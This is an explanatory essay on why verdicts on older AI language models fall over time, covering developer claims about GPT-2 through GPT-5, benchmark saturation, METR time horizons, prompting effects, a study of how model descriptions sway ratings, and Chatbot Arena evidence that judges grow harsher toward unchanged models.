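# Why older AI models look weak in hindsight, and what this says about forecasts of AI progress

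## How verdicts on the same AI model have changed since its release

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its developer trains it on a large body of writing by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its predictions become good. The developer then releases the model to other people, either by publishing the weights or by offering access through a website or a programming interface. A few years later, many people think far less of the model than they did at its release. People cite this change of opinion in arguments about how fast future models will improve, because it seems to show that people keep underestimating AI progress. Whether it does show this depends on what changed in between, so this section starts with opinions that have dates.

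OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages, on 14 February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that the model's text samples were "of unprecedented quality" and felt "close to human quality". It also reported that GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water, and that only about half of its samples were reasonable even on well-covered subjects such as Brexit. OpenAI still worried enough about misuse to withhold the full model at first and release a much smaller one. In a thread with the same title on the forum Tildes, one reader found even randomly chosen samples "extremely impressive", while another wrote that the text "isn't that impressive to me".

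Jack Clark, one of the seven people who signed the 2019 announcement of GPT-2, reassessed the model in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He called it "(then) powerful" and worried that its makers had "reacted to its shininess and novelty", which had kept them from understanding it more deeply. He still thought they had discovered something important. Clark roughly estimated that a model that cost perhaps $50,000 to train in 2019 would have cost about $250 in 2024.

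OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, at first only to invited users. Synced (2020), a technology news site, described a growing list of "jaw-dropping" applications, including an all-purpose Excel function and a recipe creator. MIT Technology Review headlined its article *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that the hype was "way too much" and that the model, though impressive, "sometimes makes very silly mistakes".

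The data scientist Max Woolf, whom Willison (2020) quoted in July 2020, found 30–40% of the tweets that GPT-3 generated usable as comedy, against 5–10% with GPT-2. Woolf called this a massive improvement, but considered the resulting failure rate of 60–70% "patently unsuitable for a production application". The praise was a relative verdict, a judgement of which of two answers or models is better. The criticism was an absolute verdict, a judgement of whether an answer or model is good enough by a standard that the judge has in mind.

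By March 2024 the public tone about GPT-3 had changed. Altman told Lex Fridman that people who now had GPT-4 looked at GPT-3 and thought, "That's unimaginably horrible" (*Transcript for Sam Altman*, Lex Fridman Podcast).

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In its launch text, the company claimed "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" but conceded that the model was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" (excerpted in Willison, 2023). A day later Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke of "a recipe for producing magic" (Kahn, 2023). In a remark collected by Latent Space, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was unsure whether so many people had ever had so much new capability to explore. Altman was again more guarded. In a launch-day tweet, he called the model flawed and limited, and said it "still seems more impressive on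 first use" than after more time with it (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

A year later Fridman called GPT-4 historically impressive and asked Altman which of its capabilities impressed him most. Altman answered, "I think it kind of sucks." He added that GPT-4 was amazing but poor relative to where OpenAI needed to get to, and that people would soon see it the way they then saw GPT-3. At Stanford the same year, he called it "by far the dumbest model" that anyone in the audience would ever have to use again, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-4 is the dumbest AI model*.

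Altman had a next model to sell when he made these remarks, and Quartz noted that he used Fridman's question to talk about how much more excited he was about GPT-5. A company that wants customers and investors to wait for its next product has a reason to criticise its current one, so his public verdict may have changed more than his private opinion. The same interest can also lead a company to praise an older model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student with "flashes of brilliance", GPT-4 to a college student with "real intelligence, real utility", and GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate (Smith, 2025). Praising GPT-4 helped him present GPT-5 as the next step up. It is therefore hard to tell which of Altman's two later verdicts on GPT-4 is better evidence of what he thought. Clark's admission deserves more weight, because he was criticising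 work that he had signed.

### Fixed models and fixed tests

An opinion from 2020 and one from 2024 conflict only if they are about the same version of a model. A frozen model is a version that does not change after release. Some frozen models are dated snapshots that a company keeps available under a fixed label, such as gpt-4-0314, the GPT-4 of 14 March 2023. Others have published weights, which anyone can store and run years later.

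The model behind a product name can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, cite earlier tests that found clear differences in behaviour between ChatGPT's underlying model in March 2023 and its successor that June. Okemwa (2025), in *Sam Altman says GPT-4 "kind of sucks" as OpenAI discontinues its model*, reported that GPT-4o would replace GPT-4 as ChatGPT's default on 30 April 2025, though programmers could still use GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. Someone who praised ChatGPT in 2023 and complained about it in the summer of 2025 was therefore judging two different models.

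Researchers who want firmer evidence than opinion use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI tested GPT-2 on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a benchmark that asks which noun a pronoun refers to, and it answered 70.7% of the questions correctly. That score fits the admiring verdict, because the previous record was 63.7%, and also the dismissive one, because people score above 92%.

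A benchmark is saturated when models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They take the scores of the five best models on a benchmark, from s₁ down to s₅, and divide the gap s₁ − s₅ by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²). The index equals 1 when all five models score the same and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error.

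Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth best scores 94%. In their calculation, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 100, so that very large benchmarks do not look artificially precise. The standard error is then about 3.2 percentage points, R is about 0.31 and the index is about 0.91, which puts the benchmark in the highest of their five bands. They found saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined. A high index alone does not prove that models have mastered the tasks, because the best models can also have similarly low scores. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it.

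Another measure, the time horizon, avoids percentage scores. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it, and has the model try every task several times. It then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. The horizon also does not cover all two-hour jobs, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine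 learning and cybersecurity.

Even this kind of verdict on a frozen model can change. METR first estimated the 50% horizon of the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it lowered the estimate by 35%, to 3.5 minutes, after expanding its task set from 170 to 228 and correcting some of the old tasks. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and random noise. The new estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes.

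METR's tasks are saturated at the upper end, and METR warns that they give unreliable figures above 16 hours. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it also reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

### Verdict, memory and forecast

Altman's answer to Fridman about GPT-4 combined three claims that need different evidence. He said that GPT-4 "kind of sucks", a verdict that anyone with access to the model can examine by reading its answers and asking what standard they have to meet. He also recalled that people called GPT-3 amazing when it was new, which can be checked against what people wrote in 2020. His third claim was a forecast that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which can only be tested against later models.

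Many people did marvel at GPT-3 in 2020, as the 2024 recollection says, but others called it mindless or unfit for production, and Altman himself complained about the hype. Someone who knew only the recollection would think GPT-3's reputation fell further than the writing of 2020 supports.

A person can also revise a verdict sharply without having made a bad forecast. In his 2020 tweet, for example, Altman called GPT-3 impressive, but added that AI would change the world and that "GPT-3 is just a very early glimpse". In 2024 he described the same model as now looking horrible. He had forecast in the tweet that much better systems would follow, and GPT-4 had followed. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he made a similar forecast about GPT-4 soon after its launch, saying that people would look back on it as "a very early AI". Anyone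 who expects fast progress should expect their own verdicts on today's models to fall, so when those verdicts do fall, they have not made a forecasting error.

When a forecast was wrong, the falling verdict on a model is a poor guide to whether the forecast was too high or too low. OpenAI's 2019 announcement named things that systems like GPT-2 could make possible, from writing assistants to automated spam and fake news articles. Clark judged in 2024 that all of it had happened, but mostly with much better models released far later, and that the effects had so far been less significant than the team had expected. The people who had been impressed by GPT-2 had therefore expected too much too soon, but somebody who knew only that it now looks weak could easily have guessed that they had expected too little. Clark's forecasts were about AI's effects on the world, though, and a forecast of the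 models' abilities could have been too low.

### Four sources of a changed verdict

A person's opinion of a model may fall because their first impression was mistaken. OpenAI chose its published GPT-2 samples by hand, said so in a footnote, and noted that getting a good sample usually took a few tries. A reader who took those samples for typical output rated the model too highly at first, and lowering that opinion later would correct the mistake.

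The judge may instead have become harder to satisfy. Perceived quality is how good an answer seems to a particular judge, which depends on the answer, the task and how closely the judge looks. The judge's standard is the perceived quality an answer must reach to be accepted. Someone who has grown used to GPT-4, or has seen its output beside GPT-3's, may hold GPT-3 to a higher standard than before. Someone who has learned to check for invented facts may have the same standard as in 2020 but still find faults in an answer that once passed. Chen and colleagues count both changes as the judge becoming pickier. They found that voters who compared the same unchanged models without knowing their names rejected both answers more often as the months went by.

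The company may also have updated or replaced the model behind a familiar name, in which case the two verdicts do not conflict. This cannot happen with a frozen model, but other things can still differ, such as the questions people ask it.

The last possibility is that people misremember how impressed they were at first, which makes their change of mind seem larger or smaller than it was. OpenAI's announcement and Altman's tweet show what each thought at the time, but a user who wrote nothing down in 2020 has only memory to rely on.

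## How people form a first verdict on a new model

Most people first hear about a new model through its developer's claims. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it highlighted exam scores. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the company's claim that GPT-4 scored among the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass to practise, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%. Most readers have some idea of what a person who scores in the top 10% can do, so they may credit the model with many skills the exam did not test.

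Altman tried to lower expectations for GPT-4. He suggested before the launch that people would be disappointed, and warned on the day that the model seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it. But for GPT-5, in August 2025, he promised "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". In *GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that a few days later hardly anybody believed this, and that 3,000 people had successfully petitioned OpenAI to bring back an older model.

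Three thousand people are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and they may have preferred the older model for reasons unrelated to Altman's promise. It is unclear from this episode how much of the disappointment came from the description and how much from the model itself. To separate the two, an experimenter has to give people the same model with different descriptions.

### One model, three descriptions

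In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 162 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a paid-study website. The six frozen models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4. Each participant saw a page with a model's name and release year, ratings from 1 to 4 for its reasoning, speed and creativity, and a comparison with other models from the same company. Of the participants, 54 read about the model they were about to use, 54 about a stronger one and 54 about a weaker one, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

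The participants then worked with the model on three tasks. They tried to produce an image that matched a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny phrases for sets of letters such as CRTW. They also rated the model before and after this work. One questionnaire covered its usefulness and ease of use, and another covered how intelligent it seemed. The average ratings before use followed the descriptions:

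| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Perceived intelligence (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Understated | 3.96 | 4.79 |

On both scales, the overstated and understated groups differed by more than chance would easily explain. Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from the understated group, whose rating was 0.54 points below the matched group's. The overstated group's rating was only 0.13 points above the matched group's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

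After participants used the model, the groups' ratings moved closer together. Those who had read an overstated description lowered their ratings, and those who had read an understated one raised them. The less accurate the description, the more participants revised their ratings. Some of the gap remained at the end of the session.

The correctly informed participants' opinions of the model also fell slightly. Morabito and colleagues suggest that even an accurately described model can mildly disappoint, but the decline could be due to chance. If it is real, opinions of a model can fall even when its developer has not exaggerated, people have no better model to compare it with, and their standards have not had months to rise.

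The descriptions had no clear effect on the quality of the work. GPT-5 graded every final product against a list of criteria. Using a model one tier stronger raised the grades by 0.44 standard deviations, while reading a description one step more flattering raised them by 0.14, which chance could explain. Participants who produced better work did not raise their opinion of the model more than others did. Opinions rose among people who felt the model had met or exceeded their expectations, and among those who had become more confident working with it.

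The descriptions did seem to affect how people worked. On the letters task, participants who believed they had a stronger model sent more and shorter messages, and the phrases they handed in were closer to the model's wording. Those who expected a weaker model wrote longer messages and built on its suggestions more often.

The experiment was small, with nine people for each pairing of a real model with a described one. Each person took part in a single session and had to spend at least five minutes on each task, so the experiment didn't test whether the gap would survive a week of use. The descriptions had their largest effects on the letters task, which always came last. This may be because the task was so open-ended, or because the effects had built up over the session. GPT-5's grades also agreed only weakly with human raters' grades (a correlation of about 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement),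 though the human raters agreed with one another no better. Grades this noisy could hide a small effect of the description on quality, or a link between the quality of the work and the change in opinion.

The paper is also inconsistent about when participants gave their first ratings. It treats these ratings as an effect of the description when reporting results, but its procedure places them before participants saw the description. If the ratings did come first, the description cannot have caused the differences in the table, and the groups may have converged only because unusually high or low ratings tend to move back towards the average. But chance alone would produce such a large gap in perceived intelligence less than once in a thousand such experiments, so an error in the write-up seems more likely.

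### Chosen examples and fluent text

Developers usually announce a model with examples of its output that they have chosen themselves. The best-known example from GPT-2's announcement in 2019 was a news story about unicorns. OpenAI's researchers wrote the opening, in which a scientist discovers a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story with a named biologist, quotations and a theory of where the unicorns came from. The researchers picked this continuation from ten that GPT-2 had generated.

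Some readers knew about the selection and admired the story anyway. Platypus Innovation Blog's *GPT-2* (2019), posted the day after the announcement, explained that the researchers had filtered out the duds but still called the result "very very impressive". Seattle Review of Books' *AI is too good at writing* (2019) called the examples "kind of stunning".

Readers who know that somebody selected a sample still don't know how far to discount it. Suppose a model writes a good story with probability p on each try. The chance of at least one good story in ten tries is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. That is 99.9% for a model that succeeds half the time, 89% for one that succeeds on one try in five, and 65% for one that succeeds on one try in ten. One good story out of ten therefore proves that the model can write such a story, but is weak evidence of how often it does.

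OpenAI wrote that it believed its hand-chosen samples were "not too unrepresentative" of what the model produced. It also released 500 random samples, some clearly weaker than the hand-chosen ones. Readers could therefore have checked at the time how typical the unicorn story was.

Fluent text can mislead readers even when nobody has cherry-picked it. People who write smooth, well-organised English usually keep track of what they are describing, and readers are used to relying on this. GPT-2 often produced fluent text that contradicted itself. In the unicorn story, the scientist names the animals after their distinctive horn, and the next sentence describes them as having four horns.

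OpenAI's researchers saw a similar weakness when they had GPT-2 summarise news articles. The results read like summaries but often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 points on a standard measure of word overlap with reference summaries, while three random sentences from the article averaged 21.0. A reader would have noticed mainly the good prose at first, then thought less of the summary after checking it against the article.

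### The first few tasks

Altman's warning about GPT-4 concerned what happens once people try a model themselves. One possible explanation for the warning is that new users try only a few tasks. If a model fails on one task in ten, 73% of users who try three tasks will see no failures, but only about one in 200 users who try fifty tasks will see none.

This explanation is incomplete, because the other 27% of users see at least one failure in their first three tasks and may conclude that the model is much worse than it is. The average failure rate users observe is still one in ten. Trying only a few tasks makes first verdicts vary more, but does not by itself make them too favourable on average.

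First use can be more impressive on average only if something else changes between the first tasks and the later ones. People may start with requests that are easy for the model, such as a short poem, and only later give it real work. They may also overlook faults at first and gradually learn what to check. Guzman noted that GPT-4 still tended to invent facts and present them as true, which users will notice only if they already know the facts or look them up.

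Easy first tasks can also hide how much a new model has improved. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it said that the difference from GPT-3.5 could be subtle in casual conversation and appeared only when a task was complex enough. Someone who only chatted with both models might therefore have overrated GPT-4's abilities while underrating its improvement over GPT-3.5.

People's opinion of a model does not always fall as they use it more. The writer Gwern, who had used GPT-2 extensively, was impressed by GPT-3's published results and was still impressed after trying the model for a week. Gwern had seen GPT-3 handle abstractions, such as parodies of a style, that GPT-2 had never managed. This is one enthusiast's judgement, but someone who already knew how GPT-2 failed was less likely than a newcomer to be misled by fluent prose.

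### When the first verdict is too low

A user can also underestimate a model by asking for something in a way that doesn't bring out its abilities. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed how large this effect can be. The researchers tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Their tests included MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve. When asked for the answer straight away, the model solved 17.7% of these problems.

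The researchers then began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", and the model continued by writing out its reasoning. They gave the problem and this reasoning back to the model, with a second phrase to prompt the final number. The model now solved 78.7% of the problems. On GSM8K, another set of math word problems, its score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

The model's weights were the same in both tests, so it had not learned any arithmetic between them. Each word a language model writes depends on the text before it, so writing out the steps lets the model use the result of each step in the next one, instead of having to produce the final number all at once.

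The exact wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, and the nine that encouraged reasoning produced scores between 45.7% and 78.7%. "Let's think" reached 57.5%. Irrelevant or misleading phrases did not help. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, and a phrase about the earth being round scored 9.3%. The model scored higher still, 93.0%, when the researchers first showed it eight solved examples with the reasoning written out.

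Anyone who had tried the model on such problems without asking for the steps could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that it could not do them. A failed prompt shows only that this prompt did not bring out the ability. A success is stronger evidence, provided the prompt did not give away the answer and the model did not just guess well. The best score anyone has obtained from a frozen model is therefore a minimum for what it can do, and that minimum can rise long after release.

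A low score may not measure the ability in question. Kojima and colleagues asked a language model whether a coin was still heads up after four people had each either flipped it or left it alone. The model was right 12.8% of the time with one phrase asking for the final answer, and 53.8% of the time with another. Guessing would be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question, so the second score was no better than guessing. The first was too low for ignorance alone to explain, and probably came from answers in the wrong form. When the model reasoned step by step, it scored around 90%.

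Repeated failures are evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and that a sensible prompt would reveal the ability 30% of the time if the model has it. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability drops to 41%. After ten independent failures, it is about 3%. But a user who rewords the same question ten times, without ever asking the model to show its steps, has not made ten independent attempts and should be less confident that the model lacks the ability.

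Better prompting did not fix every failure either. The step-by-step phrase did not improve scores on tests of common sense, and it was not effective with small models.

Some arguments about the future of AI rest partly on errors that people meet in casual use. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, is not close. One reason it gives is that models make major mistakes on simple thinking tasks, such as failing to see that an event in 2025 could not have caused one in 2024. Such a mistake is good evidence that a model is unreliable, but weaker evidence that it cannot answer such questions correctly if someone words them differently.

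Disappointment with a launch can lead to a similar mistake. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* disputes the claim that AGI had been shown not to be imminent, and objects that the only reason given was "GPT-5". A model can fall well short of its developer's promises and still be a large improvement on the one before, so disappointment alone does not show how fast AI is advancing.

### The "Sparks" paper

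In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft had struck a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI that January, so their employer had an interest in a favourable verdict. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck said he had at first suspected that GPT-4's good answers to mathematical puzzles came from similar text on the internet. He changed his mind after asking it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making pictures with code. The drawing was abstract, but the parts of a unicorn were recognisable, and Bubeck concluded that the model "really understands what is a unicorn".

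This was a better test than most first impressions rely on. Bubeck chose a task he was fairly sure nobody had put online, and his team ran further experiments to check that GPT-4 had not copied the drawing. They had good grounds for saying that it could combine the parts of a familiar idea in an unfamiliar medium. But success on one kind of task does not show how far an ability extends, so Bubeck needed much more evidence than drawings to conclude that he was looking at "a real artificial intelligence".

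Bubeck himself warned against drawing some conclusions from GPT-4's test results. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon questions it outscored every human user of the practice website. He said it would be "a little bit misleading" to infer that Amazon could hire it. Such interviews, like the bar exam, do not test whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, because human candidates can be assumed to. Bubeck added that the standard benchmarks might have been in GPT-4's training data, which would make high scores on them hard to interpret.

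Bubeck also described clear failures. In one test he gave GPT-4 a sum, 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, and asked which single digit to change to alter the result in a certain way. GPT-4 picked a digit without working out the consequences, then made repeated mistakes when justifying that choice. He considered this inability to plan ahead a very serious limitation.

Later tests support what he reported about memory and planning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides intelligence into ten groups of abilities, taken from a theory of human intelligence, and gives each group up to 10 points. A model that matched a well-educated adult would score 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-4 earned 8 points for general knowledge and 6 for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories or for on-the-spot reasoning, which includes planning.

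Bubeck's claim that GPT-4 was "absolutely superhuman at coding" has held up less well. METR estimates that GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of only a few minutes, so it was not a superhuman programmer in any general sense, even if it could write short pieces of code faster than any person.

Bubeck also thought that the ability to explain and discuss answers was essential to intelligence, and that GPT-4 had it. But a good conversation is not enough to establish understanding, because it can hide inconsistent answers. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tested a later OpenAI model by having it predict people's actions from their mental states and infer their mental states from their actions. If GPT-4o had a consistent picture of other minds, the two sets of answers would fit together, but they did not, even on a generous measure that required only one of the inferred mental states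 to lead to the observed action. This is only indirect evidence about GPT-4.

Whether GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI depends on the definition. "Sparks" means only a beginning, so a model that earned points in six of the ten groups might qualify. The total of 27 is also less precise than it looks, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight all ten groups equally. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that their definition does not specify whether an ability counts if the model shows it only when prompted. GPT-4's zero for reasoning, like text-davinci-002's 17.7% on MultiArith, might therefore understate what the model could do with a different prompt.

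Bubeck was more cautious about later models than about GPT-4. He said GPT-4 could not prove theorems that people did not already know how to prove. He thought it plausible, but not certain, that AI would do so one day. He also asked what it would mean if GPT-5 proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with a proof that a computer could check but no human could understand.

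## Why an unchanged model is judged more harshly over time

People who overrate a new model will think less of it once they have used it more. But opinions of an unchanged model can also fall when the first verdict was sound, because the people judging it have changed. Users' complaints that ChatGPT has become worse are not enough to show this, since OpenAI may have replaced the model, the users may have moved on to harder questions, or the complaints may come from different people than the earlier praise did. Detecting a change in the judges requires many dated verdicts on the same frozen models, from people who don't know which model they are judging.

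In 2023 and 2024, the research organisation LMSYS collected such verdicts on its public website, Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues analysed them, and their study is the most direct evidence that people have become harder to satisfy.

### How Chatbot Arena records a verdict

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request, and the site picks two models to answer it side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for Model A, Model B, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations are unlikely to influence it.

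A vote for A or B only compares the two answers, while a vote that both are bad is an absolute judgment, because the voter rejects even the better answer. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, a voter with standard r who perceives the quality of the answers as q_A and q_B chooses "both are bad" when the larger of q_A and q_B is below r.

Suppose a voter thinks answer A is worth 60 and answer B is worth 50, and the voter's standard is 55. The voter picks A. If the standard later rises to 65, the voter rejects both answers. The voter also rejects both if the standard stays at 55 but closer reading reveals faults that lower their perceived worth to 50 and 40. In each case the voter still thinks A is better, so a change in the judge can affect whether an answer is acceptable without affecting which answer is preferred.

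Chen and colleagues measured the models' strength with Elo ratings, a scale from chess. A statistical method estimates each model's rating from its wins and losses against all its opponents. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected score against the weaker model is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. A 100-point gap gives an expected score of 64%, and a 400-point gap gives 91%. Only the gaps matter, so adding 200 points to every rating would not change these predictions. Elo ratings can therefore show that one model beats another, but not whether people find either of them good enough.

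The average rating of the models on Arena rose from 823 in May 2023 to 1067 in August 2024, so large an improvement that a model drawn from the August 2024 contests would have an expected score of about 78% against one drawn from those of May 2023. Yet voters chose "both are bad" about as often as before, in 19.4% of all contests in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

### Harsher verdicts on the same models

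These totals mix old and new models, so Chen and colleagues examined each pair of frozen models separately. They excluded 23 model names that could refer to a changing model, such as Google's gemini-pro, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs from 1 May 2023 to 14 August 2024. Their regression compares each pair only with itself at other dates, so the arrival of better models cannot affect the result.

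On the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a plausible range of about 1.4 to 2.1. That is fast for a share that averaged 17.1% over the whole period. At that pace, the share would grow by about 21 points a year and pass 100% within about four years, so the rise has to slow at some point.

The direction of the trend is more certain than its pace. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that people judged for only about two months. Most of the long-run trend therefore comes from joining many short, overlapping series. For the few pairs with at least six months of votes, mostly older models with published weights, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

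Chen and colleagues could check the trend in fourteen pairs of models without joining any data. Each pair had at least 50 votes between May and October 2023 and at least 50 more between February and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The later votes came about 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by roughly 1.5 percentage points a month. If each pair had been equally likely to rise or fall, all fourteen would have risen about once in 16,000 tries. The true odds are less extreme because some pairs share a model and all the votes come from the same site. The pairs included some of the strongest models of 2023, so the trend was not confined to models that had been poor from the start.

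Between January and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but the stronger model of a pair won 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend over time. Chen and colleagues' estimate allows for a change in that percentage of at most about two points in either direction. The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed the same.

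This rules out the explanation that voters became careless and pressed buttons at random, since that would have moved the stronger model's share towards 50%. The ranking was less steady in 2023, though. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when few people voted and the site offered a small set of early models, and it settled only around December 2023.

### Other possible causes

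Rejections on a fixed pair could have risen because of the requests people typed, how companies ran the models, the website's design, or a change in who voted. Chen and colleagues tested each possible cause by repeating the calculation with a subset of the data or an adjustment that should have removed the rise if that cause were responsible.

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
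| --- | --- |
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for measured features of the request and conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy, single-question requests in English | 1.30 |
| Two dated OpenAI or Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
| Two models with published weights | 2.12 |
| Two models with stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between any two changes to the page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
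| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

People may have asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do. LMSYS had a language model tag every request for seven features, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge, using the same written criteria for both years. The rise was almost as large after adjusting for these tags, the language, the presence of code or mathematics, and the length of the conversation. For easy requests, the rise was somewhat slower but still clear.

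But the public records contain no text, so Chen and colleagues could not follow a single request over time. In a subset of requests that LMSYS had flagged as recurring often, the rise was 1.61 points a month, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no rise.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how much the unmeasured features of the requests would have to matter to explain the whole trend. Under their assumptions, all features of the requests, measured and unmeasured, would together have to explain about 23% of the variation in votes on a given pair of models. The features they measured explain 2%. They consider this reassuring, but the exact question often determines whether either model can answer it at all, so the true figure could be that high. Harder questions remain the most serious rival explanation, although most of the rise persisted in every test that could have detected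 their effect.

A company can also change how it runs a frozen model, for example by changing the hidden instructions the model receives or the maximum length of its answers. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in the length of the models' answers. Only eight of the 40 models they checked wrote answers of stable length. The answers of one version of Meta's Llama 3, for instance, grew by about 6% a month. Such growth may come from a change in the requests rather than in how the model was run, but because either is possible, the estimate of 1.16 points a month for the stable models is more cautious than the headline figure. The check is incomplete, because the quality of a model's answers can change while their length stays the same.

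A better argument against this explanation is that the rise was widespread. Rejections rose significantly for seventeen of the eighteen frozen models that had enough votes for a separate estimate. Different companies made these models, and all of them would have had to let their models deteriorate at the same time. Chen and colleagues also subtracted from each model's results the monthly changes on pairs that did not include that model. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Whatever caused the rise affected nearly all models alike, which is also why frozen models can serve as anchors for comparing verdicts from different dates.

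The page's design could have had such a common effect, for example if a new layout made the "both are bad" button more prominent. LMSYS published the page's source code with its full history, which contains 56 changes in the period, eleven of them large. At the large changes, the share of "both are bad" votes jumped by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, the same as at 36 arbitrary dates that Chen and colleagues used for comparison. The two clear jumps were downwards. The trend also continued between changes to the page.

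On 7 August 2024, a week before the data end, the share of "both are bad" votes jumped by nearly nine points and daily votes rose from about 5,800 to about 7,500. The jump in "both are bad" votes has no clear explanation, but leaving out that week lowers the overall estimate only to 1.56 points a month.

The voters may have changed too. If enthusiasts came first and sceptics later, verdicts would become harsher without anybody changing their mind. To check this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month. Their rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. Among 1,292 voters who judged the same pair again more than a month later, the rise was 2.30 points, with a wide margin of error. The site identified voters by their network address, so several people in one office could count as one voter, and one person using a laptop at home and at work could count as two.

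Newcomers also became harsher. Voters whose first recorded vote was in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than those who first voted on the same pair in May 2023. They had no recorded experience of the site, so practice at voting cannot explain the difference. Even if they were more demanding than the early voters, that would not explain why returning voters also became harsher. A cause outside the site that affected both groups fits the two results better than either a new crowd or practice at voting.

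### A higher standard or a closer look

The votes cannot show whether people raised their standard or read more closely and found more faults, because either change can turn a vote for A into a rejection of both answers. This matters for deciding which verdict was right, because a judge who notices an invented fact they had missed before has corrected a mistake, while one who stops tolerating faults they had already seen has only changed what counts as good enough.

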